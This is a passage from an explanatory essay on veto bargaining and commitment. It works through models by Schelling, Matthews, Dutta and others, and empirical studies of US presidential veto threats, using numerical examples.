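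In 2015 Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, made a pledge that met only some of these conditions. His government was negotiating with the other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund, and had publicly drawn several "red lines". On 15 May, in a speech that Tatur quotes, he assured the Greek people that there was "no possibility or chance" of backing down on pensions and labour issues. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all the red lines. He accepted pension cuts and labour market liberalisation in return for a rescue package of 86 billion euros.

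Greece was not a pure veto holder, since it could also make proposals, but we can still apply the checklist. The creditors knew about the red lines two months before the agreement, and anyone could see that pension cuts crossed one of them. The pledge to hold them was much weaker on the other two conditions. Tsipras could lose political support by backing down, but Greece would have lost the rescue package if he had refused. Only the Greek public could punish him, and voters who wanted the package had a reason not to. According to Tatur, most observers had thought Greece was unlikely to keep to its red lines.

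Tatur suggests that Tsipras may still have had a reason to draw them, since a tough opening position might improve the eventual compromise. In Tatur's model, both sides name a price and try to commit to it, but each commitment has only a small chance of binding. When neither binds, they settle somewhere between the two prices. The side whose commitment is more likely to bind gets the larger share, even when both chances are tiny. As an example of an ordinary compromise, Tatur cites a 2015 German wage negotiation in which the union IG Metall demanded 5.5%, the employers offered 2.2%, and the two settled on 3.4%.

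A veto holder cannot dictate terms, but even a weak pledge may gain it something. Suppose that, in the running example, the proposer can make only one offer and thinks the pledge has a 10% chance of binding. Because the status quo is 0, the proposer's gain from an agreement equals the agreed figure. If it ignores the pledge and offers 0.8, it has a 90% chance of success and an expected gain of 0.72. It will therefore respect a threshold of 0.72 or more and ignore a lower one. For the proposer to respect a threshold of 0.5, it would have to think the pledge had a 37.5% chance of binding, and for 0.4, a 50% chance. A veto holder whose pledge few people believe should therefore set a threshold only slightly below what it would otherwise accept.

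### When circumstances change

The main objection to self-binding is that a device strong enough to hold against the proposer will also hold when the veto holder has good reason to change its mind. Suppose that after the house buyer makes his bet, someone else offers the seller $18,000. The buyer would be willing to pay $19,000, but with the forfeit the house would cost him $24,000, so he loses a house that was worth more to him than to his rival.

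In this case, the buyer himself would want to cancel the bet, and the third party would probably agree for a small sum. The third party's willingness to cancel, which let the seller defeat the bet, would help the buyer here. Betting with a thousand people would have protected him better against the seller but left him unable to get out.

The usual reply is to add an escape clause under which the bet lapses if, for instance, the seller receives a written offer of more than $16,000 from somebody else. But such a clause gives the seller a reason to arrange a sham offer. Schelling's list of questions to ask about any negotiation includes the use of agents who pretend to be interested parties.

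Schelling argued that any loophole the other side can see makes a threat less credible, as does any room for judgement about when to carry it out. Once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer to avoid the consequences, so both will look for a reading of the terms that lets them. His example is from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would adjust its aid to reward countries with sound policies and penalise others. The scheme was not very plausible, because the amounts depended on judgement and nobody knew what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could check whether the agency had done as it said.

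We can roughly estimate the effect of a loophole with the same arithmetic as for a weak pledge. Suppose a pledge binds completely unless the veto holder can argue its way out, and the proposer must make its single offer without knowing whether that argument will succeed.

| Chance that the loophole works | Lowest threshold the proposer respects |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.72 |
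| 100% | 0.8 |

A loophole that works half the time does not worsen the offer the veto holder gets, because the proposer would rather take 0.4 for certain than gamble on 0.8. This is more encouraging than Schelling's warning, but it depends heavily on the proposer not knowing whether the loophole is open. If the proposer can tell when it is open, or can open it, the proposer will wait for that moment and ask for 0.8.

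A ratification requirement needs no escape clause for a change in the status quo, because the members can vote differently when rejection becomes worse for them. If the status quo falls from 0 to −0.1, the committee that needs four votes will accept up to 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the middle member loses 0.3. A single veto holder who had used a penalty of 0.2 to hold a threshold of 0.6 would get the same offer, but could accept it only by breaking its pledge.

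## Whether announced veto threats have moved proposals

The devices in the last section all penalize a veto holder for backing down. American presidents routinely threaten vetoes, usually without arranging any such penalty, yet Congress often changes its bills afterwards. One explanation is that presidents who back down are penalized anyway. A rival explanation accounts for the changes even if backing down carries no penalty.

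### How a costless threat can work

In *Veto Threats*, Matthews (1989) assumed that Congress does not know the president's ideal point. The president speaks first, Congress makes one proposal, and the president signs or vetoes it. He loses nothing by saying one thing and doing another, so game theorists call such statements "cheap talk". His statement can affect the proposal only if Congress learns something from it about his ideal point.

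We can illustrate this by changing the running example so that the proposer thinks it may face any of four types of veto holder. The status quo is still 0 and the proposer's ideal point is still 1.

| Type | Ideal point | Highest proposal it accepts | Probability | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 1 | 2 | 50% | Promises to accept |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 1.2 | 25% | Threatens a veto |
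| Extreme | 0.4 | 0.8 | 15% | Threatens a veto |
| Recalcitrant | −0.2 | 0 | 10% | Threatens a veto |

If the veto holder could not speak, the proposer would ask for 1. The first two types would accept, so the proposer's expected gain would be 0.75. The extreme type would also accept an offer of 0.8, but the expected gain would then be only 0.72.

A threat changes the proposer's calculation because it rules out the accommodating type, which wants 1 and so has no reason to threaten. Among the three remaining types, a proposal of 1 succeeds half the time, for an expected gain of 0.5, while 0.8 succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.64. The proposer therefore proposes 0.8 after a threat and 1 after a promise.

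The moderate type is bluffing when it threatens a veto, because it would have accepted 1. The threat gets it 0.8 instead, which halves its loss from 0.4 to 0.2. The bluff works because the extreme type, which would reject 1, makes the same threat. The proposer's expected gain also rises, from 0.75 to 0.82, because it no longer loses the deal with the extreme type.

The extreme type, the veto holder from the earlier examples, gains nothing. The compromise of 0.8 is exactly its limit, so it still loses 0.4. A threat with no penalty for backing down helps only a veto holder that is less strict than the one the proposer has in mind when it compromises. With a penalty of 0.4, the extreme type would have got its ideal point.

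Matthews proved that, however finely graded the veto holder's threats are, they can lead to at most two different proposals, one of which is the proposer's favourite. If one message led to an offer of 0.5 and another to 0.8, a veto holder that preferred 0.8 would have an ideal point above 0.65 and would therefore accept anything up to 1.3. On hearing the second message, the proposer would ask for 1, its favourite, instead of 0.8, so only one compromise can survive. The abstract of *Veto Threats* notes that this compromise is also the only proposal that is ever vetoed. In the example, the recalcitrant type rejects 0.8, whereas the proposer offers 1 only to a veto holder that has promised to accept it.

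There is always another equilibrium in which threats have no effect. If Congress ignores the president's threats, he may as well make them at random, which gives Congress good reason to ignore them. Cameron and McCarty add that in some cases this is the only equilibrium. If the accommodating type's ideal point were 0.85, for instance, it would prefer 0.8 to 1 and would also make the threat. The proposer would then learn nothing from a threat and would go back to proposing 1.

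### A test on 443 bills

Cameron and colleagues tested this model against Ingberman and Yao's commitment model. They started with the 2,284 bills above a minimum level of importance that Congress sent to presidents for the first time between 1945 and 1992. They took all 162 that were vetoed and a random sample of 281 that were signed, deliberately overrepresenting landmark laws.

Coders searched presidential papers, congressional almanacs and two newspapers for threats against each bill. They counted explicit or strongly implied threats from the president or certain officials, but not a congressman's guess. To measure concessions, they compared the final bill with the objections in the threat. At least two people coded each bill independently, and they agreed 96% of the time on threats and 91% on concessions.

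Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of the 443 bills. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of all threatened bills, based on the study's sampling weights.

| Concession | Signed | Vetoed, veto stood | Vetoed, then overridden | Total | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27 | 6 | 33 | 10% |
| Some | 27 | 29 | 7 | 63 | 64% |
| Full capitulation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 26% |

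The sample contains every vetoed bill but only about one in 17 of the ordinary bills that presidents signed. All 33 bills without a concession ended in a veto, so they are heavily overrepresented. After weighting to correct for this, the share of threats that won no concession is about a tenth, compared with almost a third in the unweighted sample.

The strongest evidence against the commitment model is the 27 bills that presidents signed after only partial concessions. In that model, the president never has to break his pledge, but a president who signs a bill that meets only some of his objections seems to have broken it. By the weighted estimate, this happened with 53% of threatened bills.

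That figure is imprecise because seven ordinary bills account for about 70% of the weighted total of broken pledges. If the random sample had included only four of them, the estimate would have been about 44%. Even so, the model allows no broken pledges, and Cameron and colleagues calculate that coding errors would have to affect more than half of the observations to explain them.

The 29 bills that presidents vetoed for good after partial concessions are also a problem for the commitment model. It assumes that both sides know each other's limits, so Congress should not pass a bill that will fail. Such failures are normal in Matthews's model, because Congress compromises without knowing whether the president is the recalcitrant type.

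Matthews's model fits better partly because it rules out less. There are 12 possible combinations of threat, concession, veto and override. The commitment model excludes seven of them and Matthews's model only three. It excludes even those three only because Cameron and colleagues added two assumptions, without which almost any record would have been consistent with it. They assumed that threats convey information whenever they can, and that presidents make no threats when Congress would ignore them. The 33 threats that brought no concession contradict the model and these assumptions taken together, and there is no way to tell which is at fault. (In many of these cases Congress had overridden the veto or come close, so it may have had little need to concede.)

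The test also treats every threat as a pledge. A president who lists five objections may intend to insist on only three. If Congress meets those three and he signs, he appears to have broken a commitment, even though he gave up nothing he meant to defend. The result is therefore good evidence that most veto threats are not binding pledges, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a president does bind himself. Cameron and colleagues conclude that commitment threats occur but are rare.

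### Three famous pledges

None of the three most memorable examples of veto threats is a clear success: Ronald Reagan's invitation to "tax increasers" to "make my day", George H. W. Bush's "read my lips", and Bill Clinton's promise to veto health insurance bills without universal coverage.

Reagan made his threat in 1985, and in December 1987 he signed a deficit-reduction act that raised some taxes. He was in his second term and could not run again, so voters had few ways to punish him personally.

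Bush did face another election. He had promised "no new taxes" in his 1988 campaign but accepted tax increases in a 1990 budget deal. Jarvis (2016), in *The Bait and Switch*, notes that Bush's own party in Congress and the Democratic leadership more or less forced him to retreat, and that many people regard the retreat as a major reason for his defeat in 1992. If they are right, the penalty for backing down was severe, yet the prospect of it did not prevent the retreat. Bush resembles a veto holder who announces a tighter threshold than the penalty can enforce, and ends up with both the bad outcome and the penalty. But this is one election, and its result had many other causes, so it is weak evidence of the penalty's size.

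Clinton made his veto pledge in his 1994 State of the Union address. Jarvis reports that he held to it through the spring but was backing substantially weaker legislation by the summer. Congress passed no health care bill, so he never had to choose between signing and vetoing one. His threat was weak from the start because he wanted to go further than Congress did, and a veto holder in that position needs to face a very large penalty for backing down if the threat is to be credible. According to Jarvis, the incoming Republican majority had every reason to conclude that challenging Clinton's threats was a good strategy.

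Congress challenged some of Clinton's veto threats, but he rarely gave way completely. Jarvis used newspapers, almanacs and presidential papers to trace the outcomes of 54 threats. Congress gave in on 16 and compromised on 14. It stood firm on the other 24, and Clinton vetoed 22 of those bills and signed two. Some of the vetoes suited Congress, which in Jarvis's view sometimes preferred a campaign issue to a law. When Congress wanted a law, as with the telecommunications reform of 1995 and 1996, it gave the White House nearly everything it had asked for.

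Clinton's empty threats thus come to only 4% of the total, and Jarvis gives an average of 8% for all presidents. These figures use a different definition from the 53% of commitments broken. Jarvis calls a threat empty only if the president signs a bill that Congress has not significantly changed, and Cameron and colleagues found no such case in their sample. Presidents seldom abandon a threat outright, but they often settle for part of what they demanded.

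### Provisions with and without a threat

Counting concessions does not show what Congress would have done without the threat, so *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (Hassell and Kernell 2016) compares threatened and unthreatened riders from 1985 through 2008. A rider is an extraneous provision attached to an annual spending bill. Riders should be hard to influence with a veto threat, because a president who vetoes the bill to remove a rider also blocks spending that the government needs.

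*Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* reports estimates from a study of 989 riders, 261 of which had drawn a presidential veto threat. Controlling for other factors, it estimates that a rider had an 18% chance of disappearing before final passage without a threat and a 58% chance with one. If a president threatened ten riders, about four would therefore disappear that would otherwise have survived.

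The comparison is reliable only if the two groups of riders are otherwise similar, and presidents choose which riders to threaten. They may choose those that already have enough opponents in Congress to be removed, in which case some of the 40-point difference would have appeared without the threats. They may also threaten mainly the riders that the majority wants most, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

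Hassell and Kernell found that veto threats had little or no effect in the House of Representatives, where the majority controls the proceedings. In the Senate, threatened riders were more likely to face a filibuster, to be dropped, or to hold up the bill until it became part of a larger package. They conclude that by threatening a veto, the president shows his opponents what he dislikes and also shows his allies in Congress which provisions to fight. A veto holder with no allies on the proposer's side cannot count on that help, so its prospects may be closer to the president's in the House than in the Senate.

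Guenther and Kernell extended the approach from spending bills to other legislation, examining the 186 threatened bills that passed both chambers between 1985 and 2016. They report that threats warded off about half of the provisions they targeted, far more than the share of comparable unthreatened provisions that disappeared. Here too, the Senate was more accommodating than the House.

*Veto rhetoric* (Kernell, 2024) brings this work together in a book and, according to the publisher's description, extends the earlier analyses to the Biden presidency. Kernell wrote or co-wrote all three works, so they should count as one research programme rather than three independent confirmations.

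The wording of a threat also seems to carry information. In its formal statements, the White House budget office writes either that the president would veto a bill or that his advisers would recommend a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) gives counts for Bush, excluding spending bills, that differ sharply between the two wordings.

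| Wording | Threats | Never reached the president | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president would veto | 24 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| Advisers would recommend a veto | 94 | 77 | 16 | 1 |

Bush vetoed seven of the eight bills that reached him after the firmer threat, and only one of the 17 that reached him after the milder one. If firm threats had no downside, we might expect him to have made them every time. Perhaps he didn't because Congress would have held an empty threat against him later. But he may also have kept the firmer wording for bills that Congress clearly did not intend to change, and there are too few bills to settle the matter.

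### Bills that never pass

Most threatened bills never reach the president. Guenther and Kernell count 844 threatened bills outside the annual spending process between 1985 and 2016. About 78% never passed both chambers, 16% became law with the president's signature, 1% became law over his veto, and about 5% were vetoed without an override. The finding that threats removed half of the targeted provisions applies only to the 22% that passed both chambers.

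Threats may have killed many of the others, but 58% of unthreatened bills that pass one chamber also get no further. Presidents tend to threaten controversial bills, which would fail more often anyway, so the 20-point gap between that figure and the 78% for threatened bills does not measure the effect of threats. The Congressional Research Service also notes that its counts do not track whether Congress later folded a threatened bill into another one, so some bills that appear to have failed may have survived that way.

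A bill's failure is a success for a president who preferred the status quo, but a breakdown in bargaining for one who was holding out for a better bill. Cameron and colleagues left out bills that never passed, partly because neither model covers them and partly because there was no sound way to sample them. Their study therefore shows how threats changed the bills that passed, but not how many acceptable compromises were lost.

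Counts based only on formal statements can also miss threats made in speeches. UC San Diego's *Introduction to SAPs*, which tabulates the budget office's formal statements, records no veto threats for the Congress of 1993 and 1994, even though Clinton made his health care veto pledge in a speech to that Congress.

A proposer may make a concession after a veto threat that it would have made anyway. In the basic running example, where the proposer knows the veto holder's limit, it would offer 0.8 without any threat. Suppose it publishes a first draft at 1, the veto holder threatens to reject it, and the proposer comes down to 0.8. A coder would record a concession after a threat, but the power to veto alone would have produced the same outcome. A proposer that expects a threat also has a reason to pad its first draft with demands it can give up later. Comparing threatened with unthreatened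 provisions reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the proposer would pad its draft with the kind of provision that attracts threats.

Experimenters can avoid these selection problems by deciding who may make a threat. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, did this in a laboratory game, played for real money, in which a defender tries to keep rivals from entering its territory. Costless threats deterred rivals in the early rounds, and defenders who had made a threat became more eager to fight. The players did not accept or reject proposals, so the game is only indirect evidence about vetoes. If veto holders react in the same way, merely making a threat may leave them less willing to back down.

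## Stand-offs, workarounds and blame

A veto holder whose pledge is fully binding can still do badly. The proposer may have made a binding pledge too, may find a way to act without approval, or may prefer a rejection to any agreement it could get.

### When both sides commit

Suppose in the running example (q = 0, p = 0.4, c = 1) the veto holder has pledged to reject anything above 0.5, and the proposer has promised its backers at least 0.6. Both prefer 0.55 to the status quo, but if neither can back down, the status quo stays.

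Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, built a formal model from Schelling's ideas to explain why two sensible parties might both take this risk. The two sides divide a fixed sum and announce their demands simultaneously, before either knows how large a penalty it would suffer for backing down. If the demands add up to more than the sum, each side privately learns its own penalty, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has left it. If both stick, both get nothing.

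In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta (2011) works through a simplified version in which the cost is either zero or too high to be worth paying. Suppose the sum is 100 and each side has a 20% chance of the high cost. If both demand 50, they agree at once. But one side may consider demanding 60.

| Who cannot back down | Chance | Its share if it demands 60 and the other 50 | Its share if both demand 60 |
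|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 64% | 55 | 50 |
| Only this side | 16% | 60 | 60 |
| Only the other side | 16% | 50 | 40 |
| Both sides | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 52.8 | 48 |

The higher demand raises one side's average share from 50 to 52.8. The other side can reason the same way, so both demand 60. About one negotiation in 25 then breaks down, and each side's average share is 48.

Dutta shows that if the chance of a high cost is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. Above one half, the two sides can also settle on compatible demands. At 60%, for example, raising the demand from 50 to 60 would yield only 35.2 on average, because both sides would so often be stuck. So two pledges that will probably hold can be safer than two that will probably fail. (They are not entirely safe, since an equilibrium with breakdowns exists at every probability.)

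Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a bleaker conclusion. In their model a successful pledge is fully binding, but making one has a small cost, so it is not worth pledging to get only what one would have got anyway. As Miettinen (2022) explains in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, the more the other side demands, the less one has to lose from a clash, so the best reply to an aggressive pledge is another aggressive pledge.

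If pledges never fail, one side may get everything, the other side may get everything, or there may be a high probability of conflict. If pledges sometimes fail, the only possible outcome is that both sides pledge to take everything. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 and each pledge has an 80% chance of holding. Both pledges hold 64% of the time, and the whole sum is lost. Each side gets everything 16% of the time, when only its own pledge holds, and half in the 4% of cases where both fail, for an average of 18. A side that made no pledge would average only 10, because the other side would take everything 80% of the time and they would split the sum equally the other 20%.

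### When backing down is a choice

Dutta argues that a failed pledge does not force its maker to give way. A negotiator who finds that backing down would carry little penalty can still refuse, and will refuse if the other side is about to concede.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, therefore has both sides decide whether to back down after learning, almost exactly, the penalty each would suffer for doing so. The penalties can now take any value in a range. Suppose the sides are dividing 100, one has demanded 70 and the other 60, and the penalty for backing down is 35 for either side. The side that demanded 70 can accept the remaining 40 and keep 5 after the penalty. The side that demanded 60 would get only 30 and end up 5 worse off than with no deal, so it holds firm and the side that demanded more has to concede.

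When demands clash, each side would therefore rather be the one with the smaller demand. Dutta finds that if both sides face the same cost, no equilibrium has any disagreement, however uncertain the cost was at the start. If their costs are independent, disagreement still disappears as long as high costs are likely enough.

This reasoning applies to a veto holder who faces a committed proposer. Suppose the proposer promised its backers 0.6 and would lose 0.45 by accepting less. It would still accept an outcome of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.05. If the veto holder tightens its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the proposer would lose 0.05 by agreeing, so the deal becomes a stand-off.

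Dutta's example of costs that became visible in time is the clash between the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. At first nobody knew which side the public would take. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare would disappoint an enormous following if he gave in. They also showed that the government had less to lose by giving in, and it backed down.

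Which model fits a negotiation depends mainly on what the two sides can observe. Dutta's conclusion is more plausible if each side can see how much the other would lose by backing down, while Crawford's is more plausible if they meet in private and answer to audiences that the other side does not understand.

Most real negotiators can also try again after a failed round. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the two sides make new demands each time neither concedes. They agree immediately if they know each other well enough to avoid any delay that would hurt both. Otherwise they can go through several rounds of extreme demands that gradually soften. A proposer whose terms move a little after each refusal may therefore be on the way to a deal.

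*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) also allows for repeated attempts, but in its model a pledge lasts until it wears off at a random time. Both sides begin with incompatible pledges and agree when one wears off. The terms are more equal when pledges wear off faster.

The time already spent in such a stand-off does not help predict how much longer it will last. Miettinen cites a study of American labour disputes in which strikes were about as likely to end in any given week however long they had lasted. But the evidence from other fields is mixed. British health insurance claims became more likely to settle as time passed, which fits better with the two sides gradually learning about each other.

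### Several veto holders

The danger grows when several parties must all agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) studies groups of three or more who divide a sum over repeated rounds. At the start of each round, every member can pledge to reject any proposal that gives them less than an amount they choose. Each pledge then holds with a fixed probability. A randomly chosen member makes a proposal, and the others vote on it. If it fails, a new round begins, and everyone values a later agreement less.

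Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. An equilibrium without delay exists only if pledges are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough. Under any other majority rule, even one that requires all members but one, agreement is immediate. A winning coalition can leave out a member who demands too much, so members compete for a place in it by demanding less.

A high threshold thus works only for someone whose approval the proposer needs. Miettinen and Vanberg mention the Turkish president's public stand before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, which admits members only by unanimous consent. If the other members could have outvoted Turkey, the same stand would probably have gained it nothing. When a project needs approval from five parties, each of them can hold out for more, and if all five do, the project may stall.

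### Who gains from moving first

The bleak result of the 2008 model depends on neither side knowing what the other has done. Miettinen describes two later papers, by Li and by Chung and Wood, in which one side sees the other's attempt to commit before making its own. The first mover then demands less, leaving the other side with enough that a counter-pledge isn't worth the risk.

For example, suppose again that pledges hold 80% of the time, and that the first mover pledges to take 87, leaving 13. If the second side stays flexible, it gets 13 when the pledge holds and 50 when it fails, an average of 20.4. If it pledges to take everything, it averages about 20.1, because most of the time both pledges hold and it gets nothing. It therefore stays flexible, and the first mover averages 79.6. Both sides do better than when they pledge blindly, which gives each an average of 18.

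This works only if the other side knows the exact figure, so a veto holder should announce an exact number. Miettinen notes that the bleak result may return if the other side sees the figure only imprecisely.

A first mover can strengthen its position by being unreachable. If a proposer publishes its final terms and then cannot be contacted before the deadline, the veto holder can only accept or reject them. But the risk in Schelling's example of the crossed letters applies here too, so a veto holder that makes a pledge should get the proposer to acknowledge receiving it.

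Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested some of this in a laboratory in Jena, Germany. 288 students bargained in pairs over 12 euros in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. One member of each pair proposed a division and the other could reject it. After a rejection, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing, so an agreement was worth 10 euros more to the pair than a breakdown.

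In one version, the responder set a minimum that the proposer could not see. In another, the responder announced a binding minimum first. In the last, both sides announced binding minimums at the same time. A purely selfish responder who can announce a minimum should ask for 10, because the proposer does no better by refusing.

No responder asked for 10. The average announced minimum was about 6.4 euros, and the most common was 6, an equal split. When both sides could commit, proposers also tended to commit to an equal split, even though they had nothing to gain from committing. In late rounds, nearly all pairs reached agreement in both versions with commitments, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost a significant amount through rejections.

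So two-sided commitment did not produce the predicted stand-offs. The equal split probably helped, since it gave both sides the same obvious figure to commit to. Two parties arguing over a budget or a contract often have no such figure, or each has its own idea of what is fair. The experiment also made every commitment unbreakable, so it does not test what happens when people can back down and accept a penalty.

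Chlaß and Miettinen describe a related experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty for accepting less. Many chose a penalty too small to hold them to their minimum, although proposers conceded more to credible commitments. Telling responders whether the proposer had already committed did not change what they did. If veto holders behave the same way, they may fail to account for a proposer's pledge even when they can see it.

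### Going round the veto

A stand-off at least preserves the status quo. A proposer that can act without the veto holder's consent may leave it with something worse.

In the United States, two-thirds of each chamber of Congress can override a president's veto. The earlier override example assumed that two-thirds of each chamber would accept anything up to 0.6. That limit comes from the veto pivot, the member whose vote completes the two-thirds. With an ideal point of 0.3 and a status quo of 0, the pivot accepts anything up to 0.6, and so does everyone who wants a higher outcome than the pivot does. A pledge to hold 0.4 therefore gets the president only 0.6.

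| Pivot's ideal point | Highest bill that can pass over a veto | Outcome without a pledge | Outcome if the president rejects anything above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The pledge is still worth making when the pivot is at 0.3, because without it the president would sign 0.8. To do better than 0.6, he has to persuade the pivot to change position. Moving that member's ideal point from 0.3 to 0.25 would lower the outcome to 0.5.

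Many other veto holders face something like an override. For example, a manager's director may be able to approve a plan that the manager has rejected. The warning sign is that the proposer spends its time with the people who could overrule the veto holder.

The proposer may also relabel or split a proposal so that it needs no approval. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have made many international commitments as "executive agreements", which do not need that vote. A department that needs approval for purchases above 10,000 euros can split a 12,000-euro order into two orders of 6,000 each.

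Such a workaround usually has drawbacks for the proposer, such as delay or legal risk. Suppose that in the running example the proposer could achieve 0.9 without approval, but these drawbacks would reduce its gain by 0.4, to 0.5. It will ask for approval if the threshold is above 0.5 and go round the veto holder if it is lower. A veto holder that insists on 0.4 ends up with 0.9 and loses 0.5, which is worse than both the status quo and the 0.8 it would have got without any pledge.

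The lowest safe threshold therefore equals what the proposer could gain by going around the veto. To hold a lower one, the veto holder has to make the workaround less worthwhile, perhaps by applying the approval limit to a supplier's total for the year instead of to each order. A series of requests just under the limit is a fairly clear sign that the proposer has found the workaround.

Bundling keeps the veto holder involved but gives it more to lose by rejecting. With a penalty of 0.3, the veto holder can hold a threshold of 0.5. If the proposer attaches something unrelated that is worth 0.2 to the veto holder, the proposer can raise its demand to 0.7. By accepting, the veto holder loses 0.3 from the policy and 0.3 from the penalty but gains 0.2, for a net loss of 0.4, the same as it would lose by rejecting the package. For this reason, the proposer may suddenly add to the draft a request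 from the veto holder that it has long ignored.

The proposer can also change the status quo before seeking approval. If Romer and Rosenthal's highway department could demolish the old bridge before the vote, voters would have to choose between the new bridge and no bridge. A worse status quo weakens any pledge the veto holder has made, as in the emergency example.

Moving the status quo towards the proposer's ideal point can work just as well. A homeowner who builds an extension before applying for permission has moved the status quo, unless the planning authority is willing to have the extension torn down. If a proposer has moved q to 0.7 without approval, it can keep that outcome by proposing nothing, so a pledge to reject anything above 0.5 has no effect. The veto holder needs a rule, in place before the work starts, that unapproved work will be reversed at the proposer's expense.

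### When the proposer wants a rejection

In the models so far, the proposer wants its policy to take effect. In *The Politics of Blame*, Groseclose and McCarty (2001) consider a Congress that may instead write a bill to provoke a veto. Voters are unsure how extreme the president is. If he vetoes a bill that most of them like, they conclude that he is probably more extreme than they had thought, which helps his opponents. Vetoes can then occur even when Congress knows exactly what the president will accept, because the voters are the ones who are uncertain.

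We can adapt the running example to see when this is worthwhile. Suppose voters' ideal point is 0.4, and they do not know whether the president shares it or is an extreme type with an ideal point of 0.1. Congress knows that he is extreme. If the blame for a veto would hurt him by 0.1, he will sign anything up to 0.3, where he loses 0.2 whether he signs or vetoes. Congress can therefore offer 0.3 and gain 0.3 in policy, or offer the voters' ideal point of 0.4, which he will veto. Congress prefers the veto if it values the damage to him at more than 0.3.

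The tactic would not work against a president who really shared the voters' ideal point. He would sign a bill at 0.4 and veto only bills that voters also dislike. The tactic is also unattractive when a good deal is available, because Congress would have to give it up. A blame-game veto is therefore most likely when both sides care a great deal about an audience, perhaps shortly before an election, and are so far apart on policy that Congress could not have gained much by agreement.

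A pledge can make a veto holder more vulnerable to a proposer that provokes a rejection for political gain. The proposer knows exactly which proposals will be rejected, and it gives up less by provoking a rejection. In the running example, it would normally give up a deal at 0.8. If the veto holder has bound itself to 0.4, the proposer gives up only 0.4, so half as much political gain is enough to make the rejection attractive.

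Blame for rejecting an offer also offsets part of the penalty for backing down. A penalty of 0.3 normally holds a threshold of 0.5, but if rejection would bring blame worth 0.1, the same penalty holds only a weaker threshold of 0.6. A proposer that wants agreement can therefore benefit from blame too, by arranging for any refusal to be public.

Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' approval ratings tend to fall after vetoes, as their model predicts. This is evidence that vetoes hurt presidents politically, but it does not show that Congress intended the harm. Voters may dislike stalemate, whoever caused it. A president already losing support may also face a bolder Congress that sends him more bills he will not sign. Jarvis's view that Congress sometimes preferred a campaign issue to a law is more direct evidence of motive, but it rests on his reading of particular cases.

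A veto holder should suspect a blame game if the proposer knows the threshold, sends a proposal just beyond it, and publicises the proposal before the decision. Another sign is that the proposer shows no interest in a version that would pass. The veto holder can test this by stating publicly, before rejecting anything, what it would accept. If the audience finds that version reasonable, the proposer will find it harder to blame the veto holder for the breakdown. This is also a reason to choose a threshold that the audience would defend, even if the penalty is large enough to sustain a stricter one.

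## Rejecting a draft to get a better one

A rejection often leads to another draft, so a veto holder might hope to get better terms by saying no and waiting, without any pledge or penalty. Whether this works depends on how much the proposer already knows.

### When the proposer knows the limit

Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, modelled a single proposer that can make as many proposals as it likes. He found that neither the number of rounds nor either side's patience changes the outcome. In the running example (q = 0, p = 0.4, c = 1), the proposer offers 0.8 every time.

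If there is a last round, working backwards from it gives this result, as before. Patience makes no difference because the veto holder loses 0.4 in the next round whether it accepts or rejects 0.8 now. Caring less about that round therefore changes the totals for accepting and rejecting by the same amount.

Even if there is no last round, a veto holder that is slightly impatient can't get more than the status quo by rejecting everything until it is offered its ideal point, 0.4. It would rather have a slightly worse deal today than 0.4 tomorrow, so the proposer never needs to offer 0.4. That slightly worse deal is then the best the veto holder can hope for, but the same reasoning applies to it, and so on down to the status quo.

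This may seem odd, because people who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain better bargains by punishing greed later. Cameron and McCarty report Primo's explanation that both sides can already block any change, the proposer by proposing nothing and the veto holder by rejecting, so neither has a credible punishment or reward to enforce a different bargain. A perfectly patient veto holder may be an exception, but Cameron and McCarty call this a technical curiosity. Term limits may therefore not weaken a president's veto much, since a president with one year left can expect the same offers as one with seven.

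### A second draft from an unsure proposer

A rejection can change the next offer if the proposer learns something new from it. Cameron and McCarty give an example with two types of veto holder, an extreme one with an ideal point of 0.25 and a moderate one with an ideal point of 0.6. The status quo is still 0 and the proposer's ideal point is still 1.

| Outcome | Extreme type's loss | Moderate type's loss |
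|---|---|---|
| 0 (status quo) | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

Both types accept 0.5, but only the moderate type accepts 1. In a single round, the proposer can offer 0.5, which is sure to pass, or gamble on 1. The gamble is worthwhile if the veto holder is extreme with probability at most one half. The moderate type wants the proposer to think it is extreme, because the proposer would then offer 0.5 instead of 1, and the moderate type would lose 0.1 instead of 0.4.

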